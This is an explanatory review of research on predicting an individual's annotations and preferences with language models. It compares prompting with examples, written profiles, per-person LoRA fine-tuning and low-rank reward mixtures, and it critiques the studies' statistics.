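The model mostly learns which answer a person tends to give, and a simpler method does that about as well. Always predicting a person's most frequent answer was 1.9 points more accurate than the prompts on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The design may have put the prompts at a disadvantage, because in the first round half of each person's examples were neutral where there were enough of them, so the prompt didn't show how often that person was neutral.

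He et al. consider the most informative cases to be those where a person disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the item. Prompting predicted 37% of these judgments correctly on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority's answer would get none right, but both results are only slightly above the 33% expected from picking one of three answers at random.

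Swapping the labels gives better evidence that they carry personal information. When the examples came from other annotators, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. Hirota's team found much the same with experts who used six criteria to score about 300 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. For most criteria and model sizes, predictions agreed better with an expert's scores when the examples came from that expert rather than from other experts. With GPT-5 mini, agreement on whether an idea met a real need rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though agreement on competitive advantage fell from −0.03 to −0.12.

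Differences in how strictly experts score explain some of this. One expert gave an idea for customising medical-records software a 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The model also gave it a 2 with that expert's examples but a 4 with other experts' examples, though it described the idea in similar terms both times. Even a strict expert ranks some ideas above others, so comparing the top half of the model's ranking with the top half of the expert's can show whether examples convey more than strictness. With nine examples in the prompt, the expert's own examples raised the overlap between the two halves from 46% to 62% for technical validity and from 49% to 67% for market size, but lowered it from 68% to 56% for innovativeness. So examples can convey some of an expert's taste, at least on some criteria.

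### How many examples are enough?

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, by the number of a person's examples in the prompt. The first three rows come from Sorensen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model on other people's labels to make these predictions. The last two rows are averages over all the models and kinds of example in PersonaJudge, which involved no training.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
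|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions (OpinionQA) | 52.0 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | 71.8 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 76.3 | 77.0 | – |
| Harmlessness (PersonaJudge) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 50.3 | – | – |
| Helpfulness (PersonaJudge) | 49.6 | 49.1 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 | – | – |

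In the first three rows, each doubling of the number of examples adds one or two points until the gains begin to shrink, and the first eight examples bring between 78% and 87% of the total improvement. The untrained models got slightly worse with a single example and stopped improving after four. The gains may flatten early because the models mostly pick up a person's leaning and one or two obvious features of their taste, or because they make poor use of a longer list. The curves alone are not enough to tell which.

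He and colleagues report that a person's own examples have a negligible advantage over other people's when the prompt contains one example, and that the advantage grows as more are added. Their figures support this for harmlessness, where the gap rose from zero to 4 points at eight examples. For helpfulness, however, the gap was 4 points at both one and eight examples. Part of the gap at one example may come from two people who almost never answered "neutral", for whom the researchers skipped the first round.

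Adding explanations to the examples helped more than adding more examples. Average accuracy was 1.6 points higher on harmlessness and 3.6 points higher on helpfulness with explanations than with labels alone. Adding the logs of clicks and scrolling lowered accuracy on both tasks. However, a judgement took a little under a minute and explaining it took about five, so eight explained examples take a person more than 40 minutes.

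### How a written profile works

Profile conditioning has two steps. First, a model that Sorensen and colleagues call the encoder generates a profile from the person's labelled items. Then a second model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict the label for a new item, without access to the person's original labels.

They prompt the encoder to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs the rater may hold. The encoder is allowed to speculate, and the beliefs should be general rather than specific to the question. One of the resulting profiles for DICES describes a rater who reacts strongly to open hate speech, is sensitive even to unintended harm, tolerates bluntness, and may apply these criteria inconsistently.

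Preference pairs are harder for the encoder to use, because a choice between two texts doesn't reveal the reason for it. Someone may have picked an answer for its politics or because it was shorter. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a model guess at the reasons and then testing the guesses.

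SynthesizeMe starts with a model that has no information about the user. The model reasons about which answer in a pair the user might prefer, then makes a prediction. The procedure keeps the reasoning only if the prediction was right. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the batch of reasoning that best predicts a set of held-back pairs from the same user. From that batch, the model writes a description of the user, which Ryan's team calls a persona. The model then goes through the pairs again with the persona in its prompt, and the procedure selects the examples that, combined with the persona, best predict the same held-back pairs. The finished prompt contains the persona and these examples.

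The researchers tested SynthesizeMe on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, about half of whom they reserved for the final test. They kept only response pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, so a model with no information about the user should score little better than 50% accuracy. The next table gives the accuracy of two sizes of Llama model. The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.

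| What the prompt holds about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

With the larger model, the persona alone didn't help, and adding it to the examples didn't improve on the examples alone. The smaller model seemed to do better with personas on Chatbot Arena, but the margins of error overlap. It did best, at 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM, when it combined examples with personas written under instructions that the researchers had refined with the larger model. A content-only baseline, a reward model trained on many users' pairs, scored higher than all of these, at 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM.

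Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional pair between 2 and 15. This increase is hard to interpret because the result for each number of pairs includes only users with at least that many, so the users change along with the amount of data.

The personas seem rather generic. PRISM's participants had said in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each persona was a strong match for that statement. Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56% counted as strong matches. About 46% still did when paired with the statements of random other users. On Chatbot Arena, the most common themes in the personas were "Analytical Depth", "Structured Information" and "Curious Learner", which could describe many chatbot users.

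### How much information survives in a profile?

Sorensen and colleagues offer the most careful comparison of examples, profiles and demographics. They measure what each contributes by how much it lowers a model's loss on labels it hasn't seen. The loss on one label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. They define

usable information = average loss without information about the rater − average loss with it

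On OpinionQA, a survey of political opinions, the loss was 0.987 without any information about the rater and 0.829 with up to 32 of the rater's examples, a difference of 0.158 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 37% without the examples and 44% with them. The measure of usable information depends on the model, so a clue in a profile doesn't count if the decoder is too weak to use it.

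The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of rater information, always starting from the same Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They trained each decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using five random divisions. They split each test rater's labels into a support set, which supplies the examples or the profile, and a set of labels to predict. The loss without rater information comes from a content-only baseline trained the same way.

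The results below use profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, generally the best of three encoders. The last column shows the information in the profile divided by the information in the examples.

| Dataset | Demographics | Profile | Examples (maximum number) | Profile ÷ examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 (32) | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 (32) | 76% |
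| DICES-990 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 (16) | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | – | 0.286 | 0.305 (32) | 94% |
| Habermas-Likert (UK opinions) | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 (8) | 52% |
| PRISM | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 (8) | 220% |

On the larger datasets, examples usually help most, followed by profiles and then demographics. OpinionQA is the exception because its demographics include political ideology and party, which are closely related to political opinions. Ideology alone gave a gain of 0.091 nats. A profile and demographics together matched the 32 examples, with a gain of 0.158 nats, so the profile and demographics must contain partly different information. PRISM also departs from the usual ranking, but its differences are about the size of the margins of error, and it and Habermas-Likert each have fewer than 10,000 ratings.

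The finding that profiles keep over 70% of the usable information comes from the four large datasets. ValuePrism shouldn't count for much here, because its "raters" are individual values, rights and duties, each with a verdict on many situations, rather than people. A written value almost completely describes such a rater, so it's no surprise that a profile works well there.

For the other three, 71% to 76% may be too high, because the profile and the examples didn't always draw on the same labels. The encoder read the whole support set, while the prompts with examples included at most 16 or 32. People in DICES-990 gave about 400 ratings each, and support sets averaged about half of that, so the encoder typically had about 200 labels to summarise, but its profiles still performed worse than 16 examples.

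Comparing the profiles with shorter lists of examples gives a sense of how large the loss is. The profile was as useful as eight examples on OpinionQA, and more useful than four but less useful than eight on hate speech and DICES-990. Writing a useful profile also takes a capable encoder. On DICES-990, predictions were slightly worse with profiles written by two smaller Gemma models than with no information about the person.

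Sorensen and colleagues then tested how well a few shared profiles could replace personal ones. They picked 100 profiles at random and used the decoder to predict every item under each one. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best explained the training raters' labels when each rater was assigned the best-fitting profile in the set. Each new rater was assigned the profile that best predicted their support set.

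On DICES-990, two shared profiles kept 60% of the information in the examples and eight kept 93%. On OpinionQA, the paper's results table gives 56% for two and 77% for eight, though the text says 51% for two. Eight shared profiles did slightly better than personal ones on OpinionQA and much better on DICES-990, where personal profiles kept 71%. On hate speech, eight shared profiles kept only 46% and two were no use. The two OpinionQA groups were largely liberals and conservatives, although the procedure had no access to demographics. The DICES groups cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how readily people call something toxic.

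A profile chosen from eight ready-made ones beats a profile written for the person, probably because the choice makes better use of the person's labels. The encoder writes a personal profile in one pass, without checking whether it predicts the labels it came from. Choosing among the eight tests each profile against every label in the support set. If that's right, much of the information missing from personal profiles is lost because of how they are written, and testing several drafts against the person's labels could recover it.

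### The predictor had practice

The decoder in this study had learned from thousands of other people's labels how to use a profile or a list of examples. The new person's labels appear only in the prompt, as in few-shot prompting, but an ordinary chatbot given the same prompt has not had this training. The percentages above therefore measure how much a trained decoder can gain from a profile, and an off-the-shelf model may not gain as much.

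Sorensen and colleagues also tried the profiles on versions of Gemma without decoder training. The trained decoder had the highest accuracy and the best-calibrated probabilities. Instruction-tuned models were usually more accurate than base models, but had higher loss on four of the six datasets because their probabilities were less reliable. Some of the decoders' skill carries over between tasks. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the weights of decoders trained on the other five, and the loss was never higher than the base model's.

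This may be why the profiles look so much better here than in SynthesizeMe, where the Llama models were not trained to use the personas. The tasks also differ, and PRISM, the one dataset both studies used, gave weak results in both.

### What a profile offers, and what it leaves out

The best reason to accept some loss is that people can read a profile and object to it. A person who finds "possible political bias" on the list can delete it, whereas nobody can tell from 32 labelled conversations what a model has inferred from them. Such edits are useful only if the decoder responds sensibly to the profile's wording. Sorensen's team tested this by giving Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for the same item and asking which belonged together. On vaccination, for example, the profile that puts individual liberty first should go with the prediction that refusing a vaccine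 is moral. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% on the other datasets, which is good evidence that edits would have the expected effect. The study didn't have people read their own profiles, so it doesn't show whether their edits would make the predictions more accurate.

A profile is also short. The DICES profile described earlier is 40 words as printed, while each DICES example needs a whole conversation. Profiles let researchers compare people who have no items in common, such as two CSC evaluators from different blocks, either by comparing their profiles or by testing one profile on both people. Few-shot prompting works without shared items too, so profiles have this advantage only over methods that group people by overlapping labels.

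Written profiles most obviously lose numbers. "High tolerance for offensive language" could describe someone who objects to 5% of conversations or to 20%. A list of examples shows the rate at least roughly, provided the selection doesn't distort it. A profile could state the rate too, but an encoder instructed to list values and beliefs is unlikely to include it.

A profile also omits how a person resolves conflicts between the values it lists. The same DICES profile includes both "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional" and "Prioritizes intention over impact", which conflict whenever a well-meant remark is hurtful. The person's labels would have shown which value they put first in such cases. The profile also doesn't record whether a statement is based on one label or fifty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values can explain the same ratings, and that the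 encoder may then pick one arbitrarily.

Profiles also lose a person's wording. Habermas-Likert includes people's written reasons for their opinions, and the researchers trained decoders to predict this text. Examples of a person's earlier reasons helped, while profiles and demographics made no significant difference. Some participants began every justification with the same phrase, which a model can copy from examples but is unlikely to find in a list of values. The dataset is small, so the lack of a significant effect from profiles isn't conclusive.

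SynthesizeMe may lose more important information before it writes the persona, because it discards any reasoning that led to a wrong guess. In the first round the model guesses without knowing the user, so the reasoning it keeps is mostly about choices that a typical user would make, and the choices it gets wrong include those that set this user apart. The later pass, which uses the persona, can bring some of those choices back as examples, but only after the persona is written.

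## When does a separate fine-tuned model for each person beat prompting?

Per-person fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than its input, so it can use every label a person has given without fitting them all into a prompt or summarizing them in a written profile. In most published comparisons, it predicts a person's labels better than prompting the same small model does. Some of this advantage comes from learning the task rather than the person's preferences, and the advantage is much less reliable against a larger prompted model.

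### How a person's labels become weights

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here r is the adapter's rank, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold only 65,536 weights. Adapting 64 such matrices takes 4.19 million weights, the size of the per-user adapters that Sui, Malla and colleagues tested in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026).

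To train the adapter, researchers turn each label into a short text that the model should learn to write. For Par, the prompt contains the two questions, and the target is the annotator's score, followed by the explanation. The loss covers every token of the target:

loss = −Σ log P(next target token | prompt and earlier target tokens)

The training loss excludes the prompt's tokens. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which trains an adapter for each user to rewrite AI-edited text in that user's style, explains that an adapter that also learned to predict its input would be learning to write the AI prose it is meant to change. A score takes very few tokens and an explanation may take dozens, so an adapter trained on both, like those of Chen and colleagues, is trained mostly on how the annotator writes.

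Small encoders, language models that output numbers instead of text, are a common choice for preference pairs. Chung and colleagues gave one a single output, the reward, and used the Bradley–Terry loss to fine-tune it on one reader's choices. This changes all the encoder's weights, so each reader needs a complete copy.

One clear advantage of training on labels, rather than showing them in a prompt, is that the model can't ignore them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that read a person's past preference pairs as context. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs, so that the context described somebody with the opposite taste. On average, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. Some should stay the same, because people with different tastes still agree on easy pairs, but 86% is a lot. The models did use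 the pairs somehow, since adding them raised one model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have relied more on what the texts were about than on which text the person chose. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the label determines the direction of the update. If a reward model gives two texts equal scores, swapping their labels exactly reverses the gradient.

The disadvantage is overfitting. Chung and colleagues' encoders reached 96% accuracy on their training pairs but far less on new ones. The usual protection is early stopping: holding back some of the person's labels, testing the model on them after each epoch (a full pass through the training labels), and keeping the version that does best. This is difficult when labels are scarce. Holding back 20 of 100 labels removes a fifth of the training data, and accuracy measured on 20 labels has a standard error of about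 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a good epoch from a slightly worse one. Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs, which is only 80 to 95 small updates for each annotator.

Each adapter also takes up storage space. Sui and colleagues report 8.39 MB per user, or 8.6 GB for 1,024 users including the shared parts, so a million users would need more than 8 TB. The need for more training with every batch of new labels may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation this takes with a reward model that adjusts only a small set of weights for each user. A simple formula gives the gradient step for each preference pair, so the update doesn't need backpropagation, the computationally heavy pass that works out gradients layer by layer. Their method was up to 5.85 points more accurate than earlier ones.

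### Prompting and fine-tuning the same small models

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the VariErr NLI and Par datasets, with four annotators in each. Every method had to predict the same 400 judgements, four for each of 100 new items, and explain them as the annotator would. The base models were Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Prompts and profiles used 50 of an annotator's labels, while each adapter trained on 251 to 300.

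| Method | VariErr NLI accuracy, Qwen | VariErr NLI accuracy, Llama | Par exact score, Qwen | Par exact score, Llama | Par average miss, Qwen | Par average miss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels from the person | 47.2% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 2.45 | 3.19 |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 27.3% | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| Profile | 49.2% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 18.0% | 2.48 | 4.19 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.2% | 41.5% | 27.3% | 1.67 | 3.39 |
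| Separate adapter for each person | 63.8% | 51.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| One shared adapter | 63.2% | 57.5% | 44.3% | 38.5% | 1.62 | 2.05 |

Separate adapters beat every kind of prompt in all six columns. With 400 judgements, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the adapters' nine-point lead with Qwen on VariErr NLI is unlikely to be luck, though their 3.5-point lead with Qwen on exact Par scores could be.

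Profiles did badly, probably because the small model that made the predictions also wrote the profiles. For example, Llama wrote in one profile that a VariErr annotator chooses "entailment" when the context implies a logical connection between the two sentences, which is roughly the definition of the label.

The gains from fine-tuning look less impressive when compared with giving the same answer every time. On VariErr NLI, always answering "neutral" scores about 52%. Llama's adapters did no better than this, and its prompts did much worse. Qwen's best prompt beat it by only two or three points. Much of Llama's improvement from fine-tuning came from correcting its poor default behavior.

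### Learning the task or learning the person

The shared adapter in the last row of the table was trained on all four annotators' labels, and its prompt identified the annotator only by number. On VariErr NLI it predicted individual labels as well as the separate adapters with Qwen, and six points better with Llama. Yet it hardly distinguished between the four people. When Chen and colleagues gave groups of 20 of its outputs to a classifier that recognises the annotators, the classifier assigned the intended annotator a probability of 31% for Qwen and 26% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. For the separate adapters, the probabilities were 85% and 91%.

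So a model given little information about who was judging matched or beat four models that each specialised in one person. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning mainly taught the models how this group uses the three labels. But the shared adapter was also trained on four times as many labels, and the extra data may have made up for the lost personal information. Separate adapters do seem to help when people differ a lot. On Par, where one annotator mostly gives low scores and another mostly high ones, they made smaller errors than the shared adapter.

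Sui and colleagues' results help here because they trained for the task first and for the person second. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on other users' data for each task in LaMP, a collection of personalisation tasks built from users' past records. Then, for each test user, they either put the most relevant past record into the prompt or trained a private adapter on that user's records.

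| Task | Past records per user | Task training only | With one past record in the prompt | With a private adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 56 | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| Sorting news articles (accuracy) | 220 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% |
| Rating products (average miss, in stars) | 960 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 |

On film tags, the private adapter added 15 points to a model already trained for the task, so the gain must come from personalization. The adapters were trained on an average of only 56 records per user. On news articles, one example in the prompt did slightly better than the adapter, and adapters trained on a single record reached 79.3%, less than a point below those trained on the full history. The adapter also beat the prompt on product ratings, but with only 112 test ratings, its lead amounts to about four fewer errors of one star. The adapters were ahead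 on LaMP's three writing tasks too, though barely on paraphrasing tweets. The prompts in these comparisons included only one retrieved record, and a prompt with 20 might have closed some of the gaps.

### Other prompts and larger models

Prompting looks better in Chen and colleagues' appendices than in their main comparison. They repeated the prompting experiments with 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of each annotator's labels, and accuracy rose and fell with no steady trend. Given only examples, Qwen scored between 46% and 57% on VariErr NLI, and did best with 40 examples. Using profiles it had written from three annotations, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 49% when it wrote them from 50. Llama, given a profile and examples, reached 51% with 30 labels and fell to 41% with 50.

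The main comparison used 50 labels throughout, which was sometimes not the best number. If each model could use its best prompt and its best number of labels, the separate adapters would lead in accuracy by about six points on VariErr NLI with Qwen and not at all with Llama. On exact Par scores, they would lead by one point with Qwen and seven with Llama. This second comparison is too favourable to prompting, because it picks the best of many noisy scores after the test. The true lead is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

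Model size made a bigger difference. The researchers gave the same prompts to Llama 3.1 70B and the larger Qwen3-235B, without fine-tuning either model.

| Model and method | VariErr NLI accuracy | Par exact score | Par average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, separate adapters | 63.8% | 45.0% | 1.48 |
| Qwen 4B, profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.5% | 1.67 |
| Llama 70B, profile and 50 examples | 61.0% | 39.8% | 1.69 |
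| Qwen 235B, no labels from the person | 53.3% | 31.0% | 2.08 |
| Qwen 235B, profile and 50 examples | 65.5% | 43.0% | 1.42 |

The largest model matched the small fine-tuned one with about a fifth as many labels per person. It was better at the task to begin with, and the annotator's labels raised its VariErr NLI accuracy by 12 points, compared with seven for the 4B model. On VariErr NLI, its explanations were still less recognisable as the intended annotator's. The classifier gave that annotator a probability of 54%, compared with 85% for the small model's adapters. On Par, the large model was ahead on this measure too.

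Fine-tuning a small model may therefore offer little benefit to someone who has 50 labels from a person and can prompt a strong large model. Fine-tuning the large model for each annotator might restore fine-tuning's lead over prompting, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

### Training on the contrast with other annotators

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce everything one annotator wrote, including what any other annotator would also have written. Chen and colleagues add a second stage, cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO), which concentrates on how that annotator's writing differs from the others'.

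CAPO starts from an annotator's finished adapter and an item that somebody else also labelled. It treats the annotator's own response as preferred and the other person's as rejected, even though both are reasonable. For any response z, let

r(z) = log P(z) under the current model − log P(z) under the starting adapter

This measures how much likelier the response has become since CAPO began. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss:

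loss = −log σ(0.1 × [r(own response) − r(other person's response)])

At the start, both values of r are zero, so the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 once the person's own response has gained 10 log units relative to the other response. Training stops after one epoch, and the researchers choose among the saved versions using development items, not the test items.

For VariErr NLI, CAPO used only pairs of responses with the same label, and for Par only pairs whose scores were at most one point apart. The model therefore has to learn from the explanations rather than from differences in scoring. There is little reason to expect such training to improve the labels, and it didn't. On VariErr NLI, Qwen's accuracy went from 63.8% to 62.7% and Llama's stayed the same. On Par, exact scores rose by half a point with Qwen and one point with Llama.

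CAPO did make the outputs easier to match to the right annotator. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared each output with the four annotators' real answers to the same item and picked the closest. On Par, it picked the right person 56.0% of the time with Qwen and 53.0% with Llama, up from 51.2% for both. The improvements on VariErr NLI were smaller, from 30.0% to 32.8% with Qwen and from 28.2% to 29.7% with Llama, and could be due to chance. Two people also checked whether 200 explanations from each method made sense for the annotator. One accepted four more from CAPO than from ordinary fine-tuning, and the other accepted one more.

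Without the limits on pairs, the classifier recognised the annotators even more confidently, but Qwen's accuracy on VariErr NLI dropped to 57.5% and Llama's exact scores on Par dropped to 41.5%. The other two combinations of model and dataset hardly changed. Training a model to differ from everyone else can make it exaggerate a person's traits, so that its answers are easier to recognise but wrong more often.

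Fine-tuning is known to capture a person's writing style well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers with training in creative writing to compare AI and human imitations of famous authors. With prompting, the odds that these readers picked the AI's version as closer to the author's style were 0.16 times the odds that they picked the human's. After fine-tuning on the author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the ratio rose to 8.16, which corresponds to choosing the AI's version about 74% of the time. This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning can learn someone's preferences from preference pairs, because each pair provides a single choice between two texts, whereas a book provides a training signal with every word.

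### Sixty readers and their favourite passages

LiteraryTaste is closer to the case of someone with a hundred labels and no explanations. Each of its 60 readers saw 100 pairs of passages, each passage about 150 words long, and chose between the two in each pair. Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 pairs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this ten times. They left out pairs the reader had marked "unsure".

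The encoder was ModernBERT-large. For the simpler methods, the researchers turned both passages into embeddings of content and style, subtracted one from the other, and trained a classifier on the difference. They also prompted o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with five of the reader's pairs, and used SynthesizeMe, the profile method of Ryan and colleagues, to summarise all 90 training pairs for o4-mini. The paper shows several of these results only in a chart, but the exact figures can be calculated from differences it reports elsewhere.

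| Method | Pairs used from the reader | Accuracy | Training stage picked by test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 90 | 75.7% | yes |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 90 | 71.2% | yes |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 90 | 62.4% | no |
| Profile | 90 | 61.4% | no |
| Prompt with examples | 5 | 55–56% | no |
| Decision tree on embeddings | 90 | 54.5% | no |

The abstract rounds the first figure to 75.8%. The encoder still reached about 70% accuracy with only 15 training pairs, which Chung and colleagues conclude is enough for decent performance. The profile's accuracy hardly changed between 15 and 90 pairs.

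### How picking the best epoch inflates a score

The last column of the table shows the study's main weakness. Chung and colleagues trained each encoder for ten epochs, tested it on the held-out pairs after every epoch, and kept the best of the ten scores. Scores on only ten pairs vary widely by chance, so keeping the best one biases the result upward.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model chooses by coin flip on ten independent tests of ten pairs each. The chance that it scores at most k on all ten tests is the chance that it scores at most k on one test, raised to the tenth power.

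| Correct answers (k) | Chance of at most k on one test | Chance of at most k on all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% |
| 6 | 83% | 15% |
| 7 | 95% | 57% |
| 8 | 99% | 90% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99% |

The best score is usually seven or eight and averages 7.4, so a coin-flipper would report an accuracy of about 74%.

The encoder's ten tests were not independent, which makes the inflation smaller. Each epoch starts from the previous epoch's weights and is tested on the same ten pairs, so most predictions stay the same. If none changed, picking the best score would not inflate accuracy at all. But a few unstable predictions can inflate it substantially. Suppose a model always gives the same answers on eight of the pairs and guesses at random on the other two at each epoch. It will almost certainly get both right in at least one of the ten epochs, and its reported accuracy will be about nine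 points too high on average.

Because the epochs are so closely related, a model guessing at random would stay well below 74%, so the encoder must have learned something to reach 75.7%. It's much less clear that it beat logistic regression. A model with a true accuracy of 62.4% would average 71% on the better of two independent tests and 75% on the best of three. Those averages are very close to the reported scores of the neural network and the encoder, respectively, and the neural network's score was also chosen from ten. Choosing the best of ten related epochs could well raise a score as much as choosing the best of two or three independent tests. The 70% from 15 pairs is even less reliable.

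Choosing the epoch using some of the 90 training pairs would have avoided the problem. Even choosing a single epoch for all 60 readers would have nearly removed it, because luck mostly averages out over about 6,000 test pairs.

The selection also distorts Chung and colleagues' comparison of shared and personal taste. Their encoder predicted the majority choice of three readers only 67.7% of the time, and they infer that shared taste is harder to model than personal taste. But those tests had about 200 pairs each, and someone guessing at random on ten independent tests of that size would get a best score of only 55% on average. A good part of the eight-point difference may come from the size of the tests.

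### What remains without the selection

Logistic regression involved no choice of epoch, and it still beat the five-example prompts by six or seven points. This is the strongest evidence in LiteraryTaste that training on a reader's choices can beat prompting, but the comparison was uneven because logistic regression used 90 pairs and the prompts used only five. Each prompt also asked for ten predictions at once and allowed the answer "unsure", which was always wrong because the tests contained only pairs with a clear choice. Both prompted models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

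A simpler baseline than either is to predict the majority choice for every reader. Without any examples, o4-mini did this about as well as the fine-tuned encoder, so it was right roughly 68% of the time. Based on how often readers agree, a single reader sides with the majority of their trio on an estimated 78% of pairs. If o4-mini does equally well on unanimous and divided pairs, its guesses would match an individual reader's choices about 60% of the time (0.68 × 0.78 + 0.32 × 0.22).

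By this estimate, the model predicted a reader's choices less well with five examples of their past choices than with no information about them. Questionnaire answers about the reader's habits and favourite genres were more useful, and with these the model scored 61.4% without any examples. Logistic regression trained on 90 of the reader's choices scored only two or three points higher than guessing what most people like.

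## How can other people's labels help to predict one person's?

A model trained only on one reader's 90 choices has to learn both what readers can care about and how much this reader cares about each thing. Other readers' choices can help it learn what readers can care about. Several methods learn from many people how tastes vary, then estimate only a few numbers for each new person. Ten weights per person might be enough, whereas a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 65,536 weights for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

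### A taste as a mixture of shared rewards

Suppose 1,000 people each have a reward for each of 10,000 texts. A full table would hold 10 million rewards, far more than anyone could collect. But suppose everybody's rewards are mixtures of the same three. One favours short texts, one favours warm texts and one favours detailed texts, and people differ only in how much weight they put on each. The table P is then the product of two much smaller ones:

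P = W × R

W holds three weights for each person and R holds three rewards for each text, so 33,000 numbers describe the whole table. A table that factors this way has rank three, and methods that assume a small rank are called low-rank.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this to language models. R can't be a fixed table, because people will want predictions for texts that nobody has labelled. They calculate the shared rewards from a text's embedding instead:

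V(text) = A × e(text)

Here e(text) is a list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, and A is a matrix with one row for each of the B shared rewards. As in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, person i's reward is a weighted sum of these, w_i · V(text), where w_i holds that person's B weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. Training fits A and everyone's weights together, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on each recorded choice:

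−log σ(w_i · [V(chosen) − V(rejected)])

For a new person, A stays fixed and only their B weights are fitted to their pairs. This is a small logistic regression whose features are the differences between the two texts' scores on each shared reward.

Multiplying out the sums still gives each person a weight on each of the 4,096 embedding features, but those weights must be a mixture of the rows of A, which limits the patterns that can be fitted to a person's labels. By the formula for ordinary linear regression, estimating ten weights from 30 labels (B = 10) adds 53% of the noise variance to the error on new items, while estimating three (B = 3) adds 12%. A small B therefore reduces this error, but it leaves out any taste that no mixture of the shared rewards can express.

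### A small example

In this example, a new person has made three choices, each between two texts. For each choice, the table shows the chosen text's score minus the rejected text's score on each of the three shared rewards above, and the resulting difference in total reward under two sets of weights.

| Pair | Brevity | Warmth | Detail | Lead with equal weights | Lead with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
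| 1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.2 |

Equal weights, which might represent an average person, give the three choices probabilities of 50%, 58% and 42%. The weights that make the choices most likely are about 0.6 for brevity, 0.4 for warmth and 0 for detail, and they give probabilities of 77%, 55% and 55%.

Suppose text A is one point shorter and one point warmer than text B but three points less detailed. Equal weights give A a 42% chance of being chosen, and the fitted weights give it 73%. If the person picks B, refitting on all four pairs changes the weights to roughly 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30. That one answer raises the weight on detail from 0 to about 0.30, so even three weights are unreliable when fitted to only three or four pairs.

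Because the weights can't be negative, this version can't describe somebody who dislikes warmth unless one of the shared rewards favours coldness. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the same weighted sum but allow any weights, including negative ones. They call the shared rewards "reward features" and fine-tune the language model that produces them, whereas LoRe keeps its embeddings fixed.

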